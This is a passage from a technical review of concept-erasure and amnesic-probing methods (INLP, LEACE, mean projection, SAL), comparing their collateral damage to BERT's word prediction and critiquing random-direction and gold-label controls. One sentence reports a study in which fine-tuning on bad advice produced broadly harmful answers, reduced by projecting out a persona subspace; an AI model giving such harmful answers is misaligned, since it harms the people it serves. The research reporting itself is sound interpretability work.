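LEACE also keeps the mean representation unchanged, while SAL has no term to restore it. SAL can therefore shift all the vectors by a constant amount that was not present when the frozen layers were trained.

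The same reasoning applies to mean projection in BERT, because it too erases the directions along which the class means differ. In the non-masked c-pos experiment, mean projection does 3.3 points more damage than LEACE, a difference that is not due to overremoval. INLP does a further 13.9 points of damage, and any effect of its surplus dimensions must be part of that.

Holstege and colleagues found that this kind of damage can be large even when an edit targets a single score. They removed gender stereotypes about professions from the last layer of three Llama models and kept the rest of each model frozen. They then measured how strongly the choice between "he" and "she" still followed factual gender, as in "waiter" and "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit increase in the factual score multiplied the odds of "he" by 15.7 before the edit, 12.1 after LEACE and 5.9 after SAL. In Llama 3 8B,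 the factor fell from 19.0 to 7.7 after LEACE and 3.5 after SAL. Both methods reduced the influence of stereotypes to about the same level, so the comparison isolates the damage to factual gender, which was considerable even with LEACE.

### Newer models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test parts of the argument on other models, but none repeats the full BERT comparison, which removes part-of-speech information with INLP and with smaller edits, then measures the effect on word prediction.

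In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) also found that INLP removed more dimensions than necessary. They erased seven traits, such as sycophancy and humour, from representations in two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B. Before erasure, a new probe could detect whether a trait was present with an average balanced accuracy of 0.893, where 0.5 is chance. Removing one dimension with LEACE lowered this to 0.663, while INLP needed 20 dimensions to reach 0.669. Neither method lowered accuracy to chance on new examples, perhaps because each edit was fitted on only 120 examples. They did not generate text after these erasures, so the experiment does not show how erasure affects behaviour.

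In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) tried to improve Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning by weakening directions that distinguish eleven languages, then tested it on maths problems in those languages. A one-dimensional edit raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the right language from 62.6% to 64.2%. A ten-dimensional edit at half strength lowered that share to 53.8%, because the model often switched language. The result fits the idea that wider edits disturb more functions, but it doesn't test overremoval, because the two edits differed in strength as well as width, and new probes could still identify the language almost perfectly after such projections.

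The closest work on part of speech in a much larger model is *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026), which studied DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They averaged the representations of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, then removed the direction of that average from the representations of other sentences with the same sequence. This greatly reduced the similarity between sentences that shared a structure. It also affected measures of meaning, whereas removing an average for meaning left the syntactic measures almost unchanged. Even a single direction for syntax may therefore carry information about meaning. Acevedo and colleagues measured similarity between representations, not word prediction, so how much the removal harms the model's output is unknown.

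Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, checked directly for collateral damage. They trained a small model to translate English sentences into Japanese and used concept scrubbing to remove syntactic information. In the part of the model that handled new sentence structures best, removing phrase structure cut translation accuracy on those structures to almost zero. They also tested whether a linear classifier could still translate the individual content words, a task that needs no syntax. In the full model, removing phrase structure lowered the share of sentences with every content word correct from 90.1% to 88.8%. In two specialised subnetworks, the share fell by 4 and 7 points.

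The word test suggests that LEACE preserved most of the unrelated information. However, Kumon and Yanaka trained the classifier on the edited vectors, so it could adapt to their new positions. The model's frozen layers could not adapt, so the test would not detect the kind of damage that distinguishes SAL from LEACE.

### How much of the gap is collateral damage?

Treating the LEACE loss as the true effect of part of speech, and the rest of the INLP loss as collateral damage, assumes that both methods remove the concept equally well and that the effects of losing different information add up. Under these assumptions, collateral damage would account for 17 of the 21 points INLP loses on non-masked c-pos.

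The first assumption may fail because a small edit can leave more of the concept intact. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes a trade-off between completeness, how fully an edit removes the target, and selectivity, how well it spares everything else. Doing nothing would be perfectly selective, so low damage alone does not show that an edit is good. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) adds that a more powerful edit may be more complete but also cause more collateral damage, which makes any change in behaviour hard to attribute. LEACE and mean projection remove only what a linear classifier can use, but BERT may also use part of speech in nonlinear ways. INLP's surplus directions could include some of that information, in which case the damage from losing it would not be collateral.

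The GloVe results are evidence against this, since INLP's extra rounds removed no more of the nonlinear gender information than mean projection did. Nobody has published the corresponding test for part of speech in these BERT experiments.

The second assumption fails when a model has two ways to reach the same answer. Suppose BERT can identify a word either from its part of speech and the context or from a separate trace of its spelling. Removing either source alone doesn't affect the prediction, but removing both makes it fail. If LEACE removes only part of speech and INLP removes both, the whole loss appears in the difference between their measured losses. That loss is not purely collateral, because it would not occur if part of speech were still available.

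The accuracy loss that remains after the smaller edits is too large to be noise. With 47,095 test tokens, chance variation in accuracy is only a few tenths of a point, while removing c-pos with LEACE lowers accuracy by 3.9 points in the non-masked setting and 6.5 in the masked setting. Removing the same number of random directions leaves accuracy almost unchanged, and the remaining errors fall mainly on determiners and other function words, where part of speech should help most. For the 45 finer classes, LEACE lowers accuracy by 23 points in the non-masked setting and 19 in the masked setting, where the loss equals a third of the words that BERT originally predicted correctly.

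## What does removing random directions control for, and what does it miss?

Removing random directions shows how much damage comes from losing dimensions in general. In the non-masked setting, removing 240 random directions lowers BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 3.9 percentage points. INLP lowers it by 21.2 points when it removes coarse part of speech (c-pos), so losing dimensions cannot alone explain INLP's damage. But the control misses most of the damage from overremoval, because INLP lowers accuracy by 17.2 points more than LEACE does, and random removal accounts for at most 3.9 of those points.

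### The procedure and the decision rule

Elazar and colleagues ran the control in four steps:

1. Run INLP and take its nominal direction count, the number of rounds times the number of classes.
2. Draw the same number of random vectors.
3. Build the projection onto the intersection of their nullspaces, with the same formula as for INLP.
4. Apply it to the original representations and measure word prediction.

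If removing random directions damages word prediction less than INLP does, researchers conclude that INLP removed directions that matter for word prediction. If it does as much damage or more, they conclude that there is no evidence that the model uses the property. The first result doesn't establish that the model uses the property, because the directions INLP removed may also encode other information.

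Dobrzeniecka and colleagues applied the same rule to INLP, mean projection and LEACE. As a further check, they set randomly chosen entries of the representations to zero, one for each direction the method had removed. The results were the same as with random directions.

### What the control measures

Suppose the control removes m random directions from a d-dimensional space, and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions. Multiplying a representation by QQᵀ gives the part that the control removes. If every orientation is equally likely, the average of QQᵀ over many draws is the same in every direction, so it must be a multiple of the identity matrix, cI. The diagonal entries of QQᵀ sum to m and those of cI sum to cd, so c = m/d.

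For any feature along a unit vector u, the share of squared length removed is uᵀQQᵀu, which averages m/d. The control therefore keeps an average of 1 − m/d of every feature's squared length, whether the feature is part of speech, word meaning or something the model never uses. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) proves the same rule and confirms it on representations from GPT-2 Small. The rule also holds for quantities summed over many directions. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* uses it to calculate how much of a model's loss gradient a random subspace would contain.

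The loss from a single random draw varies around this average. With m = 240 and d = 768, a feature loses 31% of its squared length on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points. With m = 12, the average is 1.6% and the standard deviation is 0.6 percentage points, so the variation is much larger relative to the average.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report the average cosine between each representation before and after the edit. For an orthogonal projection, this cosine equals the length of the projected vector divided by the original length. Its expected value after removing m random directions from a d-dimensional space is therefore close to √(1 − m/d).

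| Random directions removed | Predicted cosine | Measured cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 41 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 240 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 738 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 765 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The agreement shows that the control removes what the derivation predicts. However, the figures for the LEACE controls in the non-masked setting fit only if the values for c-pos and fine part of speech (f-pos) are swapped.

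### How much damage random removal does

Together, the two BERT studies include enough controls to show how the damage grows. The table gives the loss in word-prediction accuracy in percentage points.

| Random directions removed | Dimensions left | Loss, non-masked | Loss, masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 673 | – | 0.8 |
| 133 | 635 | 1.4 | – |
| 240 | 528 | 3.9 | 2.4 and 2.7 |
| 264 | 504 | 4.5 | – |
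| 585 | 183 | 37.7 | – |
| 675 | 93 | – | 32.3 |
| 738 | 30 | 81.8 | 47.7 |
| 765 | 3 | 89.3 | – |
| 779 | 0 | 89.5 | – |
| 820 or 900 | 0 | – | 52.3 |

Removing a few hundred random dimensions from BERT's output layer does surprisingly little damage, but the damage accelerates after that. In the non-masked setting, removing the first 240 directions lowers performance by 4 points, and increasing the number removed from 585 to 738 lowers it by 44.

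The control is most useful for properties in the flat part of this curve. For c-pos, in Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' non-masked experiment, random removal left 90.21% accuracy and INLP left 72.95%. In the masked setting, INLP lowered accuracy by 23.7 points and the control by at most 2.7. For named entities, Elazar and colleagues found a loss of 10.9 points with INLP and 1.4 with the control. Reduced rank therefore explains only a small part of INLP's effect on either property.

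The control is more informative when broken down by word class, as Elazar and colleagues did for c-pos in the masked setting.

| Word class | Accuracy before (%) | Loss, 240 random directions | Loss, INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 42.91 | 3.97 | 8.65 |
| Adjectives | 46.41 | 3.78 | 11.85 |
| Verbs | 46.72 | 1.87 | 11.73 |
| Pronouns | 70.29 | 8.36 | 37.06 |
| Conjunctions | 78.01 | 5.07 | 73.73 |
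| Determiners | 82.29 | −1.24 | 65.65 |

Removing random directions does nearly half as much damage to nouns as INLP does, but none to determiners. Much of INLP's damage to nouns may therefore come from removing directions in general, rather than from the specific directions it removes.

The control also helps interpret small losses. In Elazar and colleagues' 60-round runs on single word classes, removing random directions caused losses of 0.5 to 0.9 points, so much of the 1.2-point loss for nouns and the 1.0-point loss for adjectives is probably generic, but the 5.9-point loss for determiners is not.

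### Matching by the nominal count

INLP's directions can be redundant, but random vectors are almost always linearly independent until they span the space. A control with the same number of directions can therefore remove many more dimensions than INLP did.

In Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' non-masked experiments, INLP nominally removed 779 directions for dependency labels (dep) and 765 for f-pos, but it reduced the rank by only 629 and 617. The control for dep removed 779 random directions, which erases all 768 dimensions, and the control for f-pos left three. When every vector is zero, the output layer predicts the same word for every token, which is apparently correct 4.67% of the time. After INLP, accuracy was 8.74% for dep and 14.60% for f-pos.

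Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that they cannot use INLP to establish a causal link for these properties, because random removal did more damage. That follows from the decision rule, but it is weak evidence about how well INLP targets its directions, because INLP kept more than 100 dimensions in both cases while the controls kept three or none.

The table of results for removing random directions gives a rough idea of what a fairer control would show. Linear interpolation between the results for 585 and 738 directions gives an accuracy of about 47% after removing 617 and 44% after removing 629. If the starting rank was 768 rather than 739, INLP removed 29 more dimensions than measured, and the estimates fall to 39% and 35%. INLP's results are far below all four estimates. In the masked setting, the same calculation gives 41% for f-pos and 42% for dep, compared with 13.94% and 16.96%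 after INLP.

These estimates combine runs from two studies, and the true curve is not straight. But the gaps are large enough to suggest that INLP does much more damage than removing the same number of random directions, which would reverse the 2025 result for both properties.

A control that removes more rank than INLP makes a positive result more convincing, though. In Elazar and colleagues' non-masked experiment on f-pos, removing 585 random directions lowered accuracy by 38 points, while INLP, with the same nominal number of directions, lowered it by 82. INLP did more than twice the damage even though it probably removed less rank.

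The comparison is uninformative when both edits reduce accuracy to the floor. In Elazar and colleagues' masked run for dependency labels (dep), accuracy was 4.67% after both INLP and its control, which is no evidence either way about whether BERT uses those labels. The non-masked comparison is only slightly more informative, with accuracy of 7.05% after INLP and 12.31% after the control, which left 30 dimensions.

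Small edits avoid this problem. In the non-masked setting, LEACE lowers accuracy by 7.3 points when it removes dep, while its 41-direction control lowers it by 0.4. LEACE's loss is much smaller than INLP's, but it is better evidence that the output layer uses something connected with dependency labels.

A control can also remove too few directions. In the layer-by-layer experiment by Belrose and colleagues, the control removed 18 random directions, while INLP nominally removed 360. Removing 360 at random would take away 47% of every feature's squared length on average, compared with 2.3% for 18. The control therefore cannot show how much of INLP's peak at layer 6 comes from generic loss.

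### Equal rank does not mean an equal edit

Removing random directions can change the representations by a very different amount than removing the directions the probes choose, even when the rank removed is the same. This is because representations have much larger components along some directions than others, and probes do not choose directions at random.

In the masked c-pos experiment, INLP removed more squared length than its control did, with fewer dimensions. For an orthogonal projection, the share of squared length removed is one minus the squared cosine between the original and projected vectors. INLP's cosine is 0.75, so it removed about 44% of the squared length with 210 dimensions. The control's cosine is 0.83, so it removed about 31% with 240 dimensions. In the non-masked experiment, INLP removed about 36% with 198 dimensions.

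The difference is even greater for mean projection. Its cosine for non-masked c-pos is 0.91, so it removes about 17% of the squared length, even though it removes only 11 dimensions. A control with 12 random directions removes 1.6%. Mean projection may therefore do more damage than this control simply because it changes the vectors more.

Existing controls answer this objection, because at equal edit size, removing the directions that separate the classes clearly lowers BERT's accuracy more than removing random ones. Removing 17% at random would take about 132 directions, and Elazar and colleagues' control with 133 directions lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 7.3 for mean projection. For dep in the non-masked setting, mean projection and the control with 240 random directions both have a cosine of 0.83, but mean projection lowered accuracy by 14.6 points and the control by 3.9.

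The same method gives a size-matched control for INLP on c-pos. Removing 36% of the squared length at random takes about 276 directions. Since removing 264 directions caused a 4.5-point loss, the generic loss in the non-masked setting would be about 5 points instead of 3.9. In the masked setting, removing 44% takes about 336 directions. Linear interpolation between the controls with 240 and 675 directions suggests a loss of about 9 points, though the true figure is probably lower because the curve steepens later. INLP's 23.7-point loss is still well above this, but the correction could be several times larger than the 2.7 points from the standard control.

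Squared length is an imperfect measure of edit size because it includes the average vector of all tokens. A projection may remove part of this average, which lowers the cosine without erasing any difference between tokens. Measuring the share of variance removed would avoid this problem.

*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) measures the share of total variance held by single directions. Across five kinds of representation, a direction trained to predict a score held between 1.63% and 4.82%. Random directions averaged between 0.049% and 0.259%, and none of the 500 drawn for each representation held as much as the trained one. Removing one trained direction therefore takes out much more variance than removing one random direction.

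### Correlated features

Removing random directions removes the same share of every feature on average, so the control estimates the damage from losing that many dimensions but misses the damage from INLP's choice of directions. INLP can do more damage than its control because the model uses the concept, or because the model uses some other feature that helped the probe predict the concept.

The random-direction control would not have corrected for the damage that Kumar and colleagues found in classifiers trained to ignore a concept. Random directions do not depend on the labels, so the control would have subtracted the same amount however strongly the concept and task were correlated.

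*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) describes learning a two-dimensional subspace for each of five categories in a dataset about when models refuse requests, then projecting these subspaces out of three language models. In all three models, the largest effect on another category was on average at least as big as the effect on the target category. Random two-dimensional subspaces, 15 per layer, had small and nearly uniform effects, while those of the learned subspaces were 24 to 319 times larger. The learned subspaces would therefore easily pass Elazar and colleagues' rule, although removing them is plainly not selective.

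There is a further gap in Belrose and colleagues' experiments on erasing part of speech at every layer, where LEACE and spectral attribute removal (SAL) share one random control because they delete the same directions. Belrose and colleagues matched the control's rank to the number of directions erased, drew a new subspace for each batch of text and averaged the results. Random erasure left the loss of the LLaMA models unchanged to two decimal places and raised that of the Pythia models by 0.01 to 0.09 bits per byte.

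LEACE and SAL both did far more damage than removing random directions did, so the control does not show that SAL does much more damage than LEACE. That difference depends on where the edits move the points, which comparing the removed directions does not measure.

### Properties with few classes

With few classes, removing random directions may have almost no effect. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the test sentences, one phrase replaces another, and the correct answer depends on only two features. One is how the two phrases are related in meaning, as with "dog" and "animal". The other is whether the surrounding sentence preserves the direction of the inference or reverses it, as negation does.

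In a version of RoBERTa, INLP lowered a probe's accuracy for the relation between the phrases from 80.6% to 40.2%, but the model's accuracy on the task stayed at about 80%. Removing the other feature also changed almost nothing. Under the standard rule, both features would appear unused, even though the correct answers depend on them. Removing a few random directions had no effect either, so the control gave no scale for judging the result. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that the edits removed too little from highly redundant representations.

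A single random draw can be misleading. In experiments that kept a few random dimensions and deleted all the others, as few as three were sometimes enough to preserve the original accuracy, while other draws did much worse. The BERT controls that remove a moderate number of directions look more stable. In the non-masked setting, two controls that each removed 41 random directions left accuracy at 93.98% and 93.71%. A difference of a few tenths of a point between INLP and one control is therefore not meaningful.

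### A rough account of the damage for coarse part of speech

For c-pos in the non-masked setting, it is tempting to divide INLP's loss into parts:

- 3.9 points for losing part of speech, as measured with LEACE
- 3.9 points for losing dimensions, as measured with 240 random directions
- 13.3 points that neither measurement explains.

Dividing the masked loss of 23.7 points the same way gives 6.5, 2.7 and 14.5 points. The unexplained part may include a large directed loss, but it does not measure one, because the losses are not simply additive.

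Random directions remove about 31% of part-of-speech information along with everything else, so the LEACE figure may already include some of the loss from removing random directions. The edits also differ in size, since the random control removed more dimensions than INLP but slightly less squared length.

The size of the unexplained loss also depends on the choice of minimal edit. Mean projection, which is orthogonal like INLP, loses 7.3 points, leaving 10.0 unexplained instead of 13.3.

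The greatest difficulty is that accuracy changes only when another word scores higher than the correct one. Suppose the correct word leads by 5 points, removing part-of-speech information reduces the lead by 3, and removing random dimensions also reduces it by 3. Neither edit alone changes the prediction, but together they do. That token would fall into the unexplained part even if INLP had removed no correlated feature. If either edit alone is enough to cause the error, the token counts twice.

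The KL divergence has no such threshold, and a similar share of it is unexplained. Subtracting 0.19 for LEACE and 0.47 for the control from INLP's 1.99 leaves 1.33. But the KL divergence is not additive either. For small edits, it grows roughly with the square of the change in the scores, so two edits that push the scores in the same direction produce a larger divergence together than the sum of their separate divergences.

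### Combining a minimal edit with random directions

An experiment could separate these possibilities better by first removing c-pos with mean projection, which takes 11 dimensions, and then removing 187 random directions from what remains, to match the 198 dimensions that INLP removed. If the accuracy losses from the two steps simply added up, accuracy would be about 83%.

If accuracy fell to INLP's 73%, the loss of part of speech, the generic loss, and their interaction would be enough to explain the INLP result. If it stayed near 83%, INLP's choice of directions would account for a further drop of roughly 10 points. Some of that drop could still come from losing nonlinear information about part of speech, so it would not necessarily all be collateral damage.

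Haghighatkhah and colleagues used this design in their GloVe experiments. They weighted the random directions by the variance along the principal components, the perpendicular axes along which the data vary most, which brings the size of the random edit closer to that of a learned one. They repeated the procedure 500 times to get a range of results. The BERT studies include no equivalent control, although they contain all the methods it would need.

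### Matching variance and edit size

Other controls follow the data more closely. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) argues that directions drawn evenly from the whole space are a poor baseline because real representations vary more in some directions than in others. It uses random vectors with the same covariance as the data, and real representations from unrelated text.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) builds 40 random directions from differences between the representations of unrelated prompts. These directions have the covariance of real data but no shared concept, and the study treats them as its most demanding baseline. Both studies push representations along a direction instead of deleting it, but a removal experiment could use the same directions.

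Matching the size of the edit is easy when an experiment adds a vector. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026), moving a representation halfway towards the representation of an undisturbed version of the same input corrected 51.4% of a model's failures. Random changes of the same size corrected 2.8%, averaged over eight draws per case. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) used 200 random directions for each of three seeds, scaled them all to the size of the concept vectors, and did not exclude any because of their results.

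A random control for a projection can match either its rank or the size of its edit, but not both, unless the random directions are drawn from those with high variance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) matched rank. Projecting out a learned subspace while fine-tuning a model on bad advice reduced broadly harmful answers from 27.7% to zero, while projecting out a random subspace of equal rank had no effect. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, a random four-dimensional subspace contains on average only 0.08% of a vector's squared length, so removing it usually changes the vector very little. The control therefore rules out rank as the explanation, but not edit size. Reporting both a rank-matched and a size-matched control would make the comparison clearer.

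### Running INLP on meaningless labels

Another option is to run the whole INLP procedure with different labels. Elazar and colleagues tried this with Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each word type a random label and uses it wherever the word occurs. For example, "dog" might always belong to class 3 and "run" to class 7, so a probe can learn the labels only by recognising the words.

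In the masked setting, INLP did less damage with these labels than with the real ones, but more than random removal did. Elazar and colleagues rejected the control because it erases distinctions between words, which a model needs to predict them. Their objection is sound if the control is supposed to remove nothing useful. But the result also shows that INLP can do more damage than random removal even when its labels encode no grammatical concept. Part-of-speech labels also depend heavily on the word, so some of the damage INLP does with them may come from losing word identity.

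*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning* uses the same kind of random labels as a baseline for part of speech and 11 other properties. It measures how strongly a model's loss gradients point into the subspace that a probe uses, then subtracts the result for the random labels. In Pythia-1B, the difference was positive in 90% of measurements from training step 64 onwards. By this measure, the subspaces for real properties usually matter more to the loss than those for memorised labels.

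Shuffling the labels separately for every token would avoid erasing word identity, but removing the resulting directions would probably do less damage than removing ordinary random ones. With labels shuffled this way, the classes differ only by sampling noise. Along an axis with variance λ, the noise in the class means is proportional to √λ, and a least-squares probe divides it by λ. The probe's weights are therefore proportional to 1/√λ and are largest where the representations vary least. Consistent with this, removing a direction learned from shuffled labels left the probe's performance largely unchanged in the study of trained score directions.

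### Following the damage round by round

Many of the problems with rank and floor effects come from comparing only the final edits. Elazar and colleagues also plotted masked word-prediction accuracy after every round, for INLP and for the random control. Accuracy falls faster with INLP and stays below the control's. Plotting accuracy against measured rank would let readers compare the two at equal rank, well before either reaches the floor, and see how much damage INLP does after the probe has lost most of its accuracy.

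For properties with few classes, Rozanova and colleagues reversed the procedure. Their *mnestic probing* deletes everything except the directions that INLP found. The models' accuracy generally rose faster and more steadily as they added these directions than as they added random ones, although the advantage was small for the feature that reverses inferences. Mnestic probing works where ordinary removal has no visible effect, but if the chosen directions also encode features correlated with the property, those features can contribute to the rise in accuracy.

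Researchers can also measure unwanted changes directly, as *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* does with its scores for completeness and selectivity. The most reliable methods by these scores also had the most consistent effects on the model's behaviour. For part of speech in BERT, such a test could check whether word frequency, number or tense survives the edit, which a random-direction control cannot do.

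## Does giving the labels back show what was lost?

Giving BERT the true labels restores most of the accuracy that INLP removes, and all of it for coarse part of speech (c-pos). This does not prove that INLP removed only part of speech, because the control also retrains the output layer. A retrained layer can use information that survived the edit but that the original layer could no longer use.

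### The procedure and the reasoning

The first version of the amnesic probing study, *When Bert Forgets How To POS* (2020), describes the gold-label control, which works in four steps:

1. Run INLP and apply its projection to the final representations.
2. Give each value of the property its own vector of 32 numbers, random at first, and attach the vector for the token's true label to the edited representation. Each token now has 800 numbers instead of 768.
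3. Extend the output layer to match. Each word in the vocabulary keeps its 768 original weights and gains 32 random ones.
4. Train the output layer and the label vectors until they stop improving, with the rest of BERT frozen, and measure word prediction again.

If accuracy returns when the labels are given back, Elazar and colleagues conclude that losing the property is enough to explain the damage. If it does not, INLP must have removed something that the label cannot replace. They concede that INLP may have removed unrelated properties even when accuracy returns, since the model might use the label to make up for them.

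### The results

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the control with all three removal methods. The table gives accuracy in per cent after retraining with labels. Before any edit, accuracy was 94.12% in the non-masked setting and 56.98% in the masked setting.

| Setting and property | INLP (2021) | INLP (2025) | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-masked dep | 73.78 | 87.06 | 96.75 | 96.58 |
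| Non-masked f-pos | 92.68 | 92.23 | 96.81 | 96.83 |
| Non-masked c-pos | 97.26 | 96.56 | 96.80 | 96.79 |
| Masked dep | 20.46 | 61.95 | 64.72 | 64.41 |
| Masked f-pos | – | 63.97 | 66.95 | 66.80 |
| Masked c-pos | – | 64.63 | 65.09 | 64.78 |

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues take the higher scores after mean projection and LEACE as confirmation that these methods remove the target more precisely. The table supports this for dependency labels (dep) and fine part of speech (f-pos), but for coarse part of speech (c-pos), INLP is only about a quarter of a point behind in the non-masked setting and half a point in the masked setting.

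### What a label can contribute

The output layer is linear in this control, so the score of a word is

e·x + n·l + b,

where x is the edited representation, l is the label vector, e and n are the word's old and new weights, and b is a constant. The term n·l is the same for every token with the same label. A label can therefore make "the" more likely for all determiners, but it cannot help the layer choose between "the" and "this" in a particular sentence. Only x can do that.

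In the masked dep run from 2021, INLP had apparently removed every dimension, so x was zero and the layer could only learn the best single guess for each of the 41 dependency labels. Guessing from the labels alone is right for 20.46% of tokens, compared with 4.67% without labels. The failure to recover shows that the space was empty, but it doesn't show whether BERT uses dependency labels.

The 2025 run on the same property left a rank of about 335, and accuracy recovered to 61.95%. Much of the difference between the two studies therefore reflects how many dimensions INLP happened to leave.

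In the 2021 non-masked run on f-pos, accuracy rose from 12.31% to 92.68%, although INLP had nominally removed 585 of 768 directions. A tag such as "singular noun" fits thousands of words, so the labels cannot explain most of this rise. The 183 or more remaining dimensions must still have contained enough information to identify most words.

### Recovery above the starting accuracy

Several scores in the table are higher than BERT's accuracy before any edit, so the control must add something beyond what INLP removed. Elazar and colleagues checked this by attaching the labels to unedited representations and retraining, and accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points.

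The phrase-boundary results support the same conclusion. Removing these properties had done almost no damage, so there was little to repair. Even so, in the 2020 version of the study, masked accuracy was higher after the control (59.10% for phrase starts and 59.00% for phrase ends) than before any edit (57.71%).

True labels are also more accurate than the information BERT originally had. In the masked setting, BERT must infer the hidden word's part of speech from context, and a probe on the unedited representations got c-pos right for only 84.44% of tokens. The control supplies the correct label for every token. Giving back the probe's predictions instead would more closely match what INLP removed.

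The starting accuracy is therefore too low a standard for full recovery. A better one is the accuracy of unedited representations with the same labels and retraining. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues do not report it, but mean projection's accuracy is a rough lower limit, since a linear layer on unedited representations can reproduce anything a linear layer on projected ones can do. Measured against that limit, INLP's 61.95% for masked dep is at least 2.8 points short of full recovery, though it is 5 points above the starting accuracy.

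To attach the labels in their 2025 experiments, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues had to drop part of BERT's output head, probably the small network that processes each representation before the model scores the words. Without it, accuracy before retraining was close to zero under every method. For non-masked c-pos, it was 1.17% after LEACE, whereas with the intact head, accuracy on the same representations was 90.18%. They report the gain from retraining, 95.62 points for LEACE, as a measure of selectivity. Most of that gain comes from training a replacement for the missing part, so the final accuracies are more informative than the gains.

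### Lost and unreadable information

Information is *lost* if no newly trained output layer can recover it from the edited representation, and *unreadable* if a new layer could recover it but the frozen one cannot.

Suppose a model must report a signal s, which is +1 or −1, and its representation is (s + n, n), where n is random noise with a standard deviation of 3. The output layer subtracts the second coordinate from the first and is always right. After an edit deletes the second coordinate, the layer receives only s + n and is right 63% of the time. Retraining doesn't help, because the edit removed the information needed to separate the signal from the noise.

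Now suppose the representation is (s + n, n, s), and the output layer ignores the third coordinate. The same edit again lowers the frozen layer's accuracy to 63%, but a retrained layer can switch to the third coordinate and regain perfect accuracy. The frozen layer's accuracy is the same in both cases, so amnesic probing alone cannot distinguish them.

The same problem arises when researchers delete parts of an image to find out which pixels a classifier relies on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value. An existing classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained from scratch on the damaged images reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore came from showing the old classifier a kind of image it had never seen, and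 a smaller part came from missing information.

Hooker and colleagues also built a data set with 16 features, all of which shared a source of noise but only four of which contained the signal. When they deleted the 12 uninformative features first, a frozen linear model quickly lost accuracy, presumably because it had been using those features to cancel the noise. A retrained model lost no accuracy until they began deleting the informative features.

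Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model they test is not the one they set out to explain. If the same information exists in two places, a retrained model may do well without the copy that the original model used. Full recovery in the gold-label control therefore doesn't rule out that BERT relied heavily on the directions INLP deleted. Retraining can also introduce biases. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in the scores that Hooker and colleagues' method gives to explanations of image classifiers.

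### Mean projection and LEACE after retraining

Comparing mean projection with LEACE in BERT tests this distinction directly. Both methods delete the same dimensions, so by Holstege and colleagues' theorem, retraining the output layer without a penalty on large weights should make them equal.

In the non-masked setting, LEACE beats mean projection with the frozen layer by 7.3 points for dep, 5.6 for f-pos and 3.3 for c-pos. After retraining with labels, these gaps shrink to 0.17, 0.02 and 0.01 points. In the masked setting, gaps of 2 to 4 points shrink to about 0.3 or less. Almost all of the extra damage from mean projection therefore came from information that was still present but that the frozen layer could not read.

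### How much of INLP's extra damage is a real loss?

The same comparison works for INLP and mean projection, which are both orthogonal projections. The table shows how many percentage points INLP is behind mean projection, first with BERT's frozen output layer and then after retraining with labels.

| Setting and property | Gap with the frozen layer | Gap after retraining with labels |
|---|---|---|
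| Non-masked dep | 70.8 | 9.7 |
| Non-masked f-pos | 50.8 | 4.6 |
| Non-masked c-pos | 13.9 | 0.2 |
| Masked dep | 27.7 | 2.8 |
| Masked f-pos | 20.3 | 3.0 |
| Masked c-pos | 15.3 | 0.5 |

For c-pos, nearly the whole gap disappears. INLP removed about 190 more dimensions than mean projection in the non-masked setting, but a new output layer with access to the labels predicts words almost equally well from what is left. For dep and f-pos, where INLP removed more than 600 dimensions in the non-masked setting, a gap of several points remains, which is a real loss, at least for a linear layer trained on this amount of data.

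These results don't show that everything else is unreadable. Both methods received the same labels, but the labels may have helped INLP more. If INLP's surplus directions included nonlinear information about part of speech that mean projection left in place, the true label would make up for its loss and close the gap, even though the information was still missing from the representation. Accuracy also has less room to differ near its ceiling, especially in the non-masked setting.

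### Retraining without labels

Retraining the output layer without giving back any labels would separate the two explanations. Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) did this for BERT-base in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*. They ran INLP on the last layer with the usual stopping rule, then fine-tuned the output layer on the edited representations. They argue that this fine-tuning cannot bring the removed property back, because the output layer is linear.

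The table gives the rise in cross-entropy.

| Property removed | Number of tags | Rise in loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 66 | 0.13 |
| Universal part of speech | 17 | 0.54 |
| Fine part of speech, Universal Dependencies | 50 | 0.70 |
| Part of speech, OntoNotes | 48 | 0.87 |

If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a rise of 0.54 means that the typical probability of the correct word fell by a factor of about 1.7. Retraining alone does not repair all the damage from removing part of speech with INLP. Nikoulina and colleagues do not report the loss with the original output layer alongside these figures, so it is unclear how much of the damage retraining repaired. They also did not repeat the experiment with a smaller edit, and the rise may come from losing both part of speech and whatever else INLP removed.

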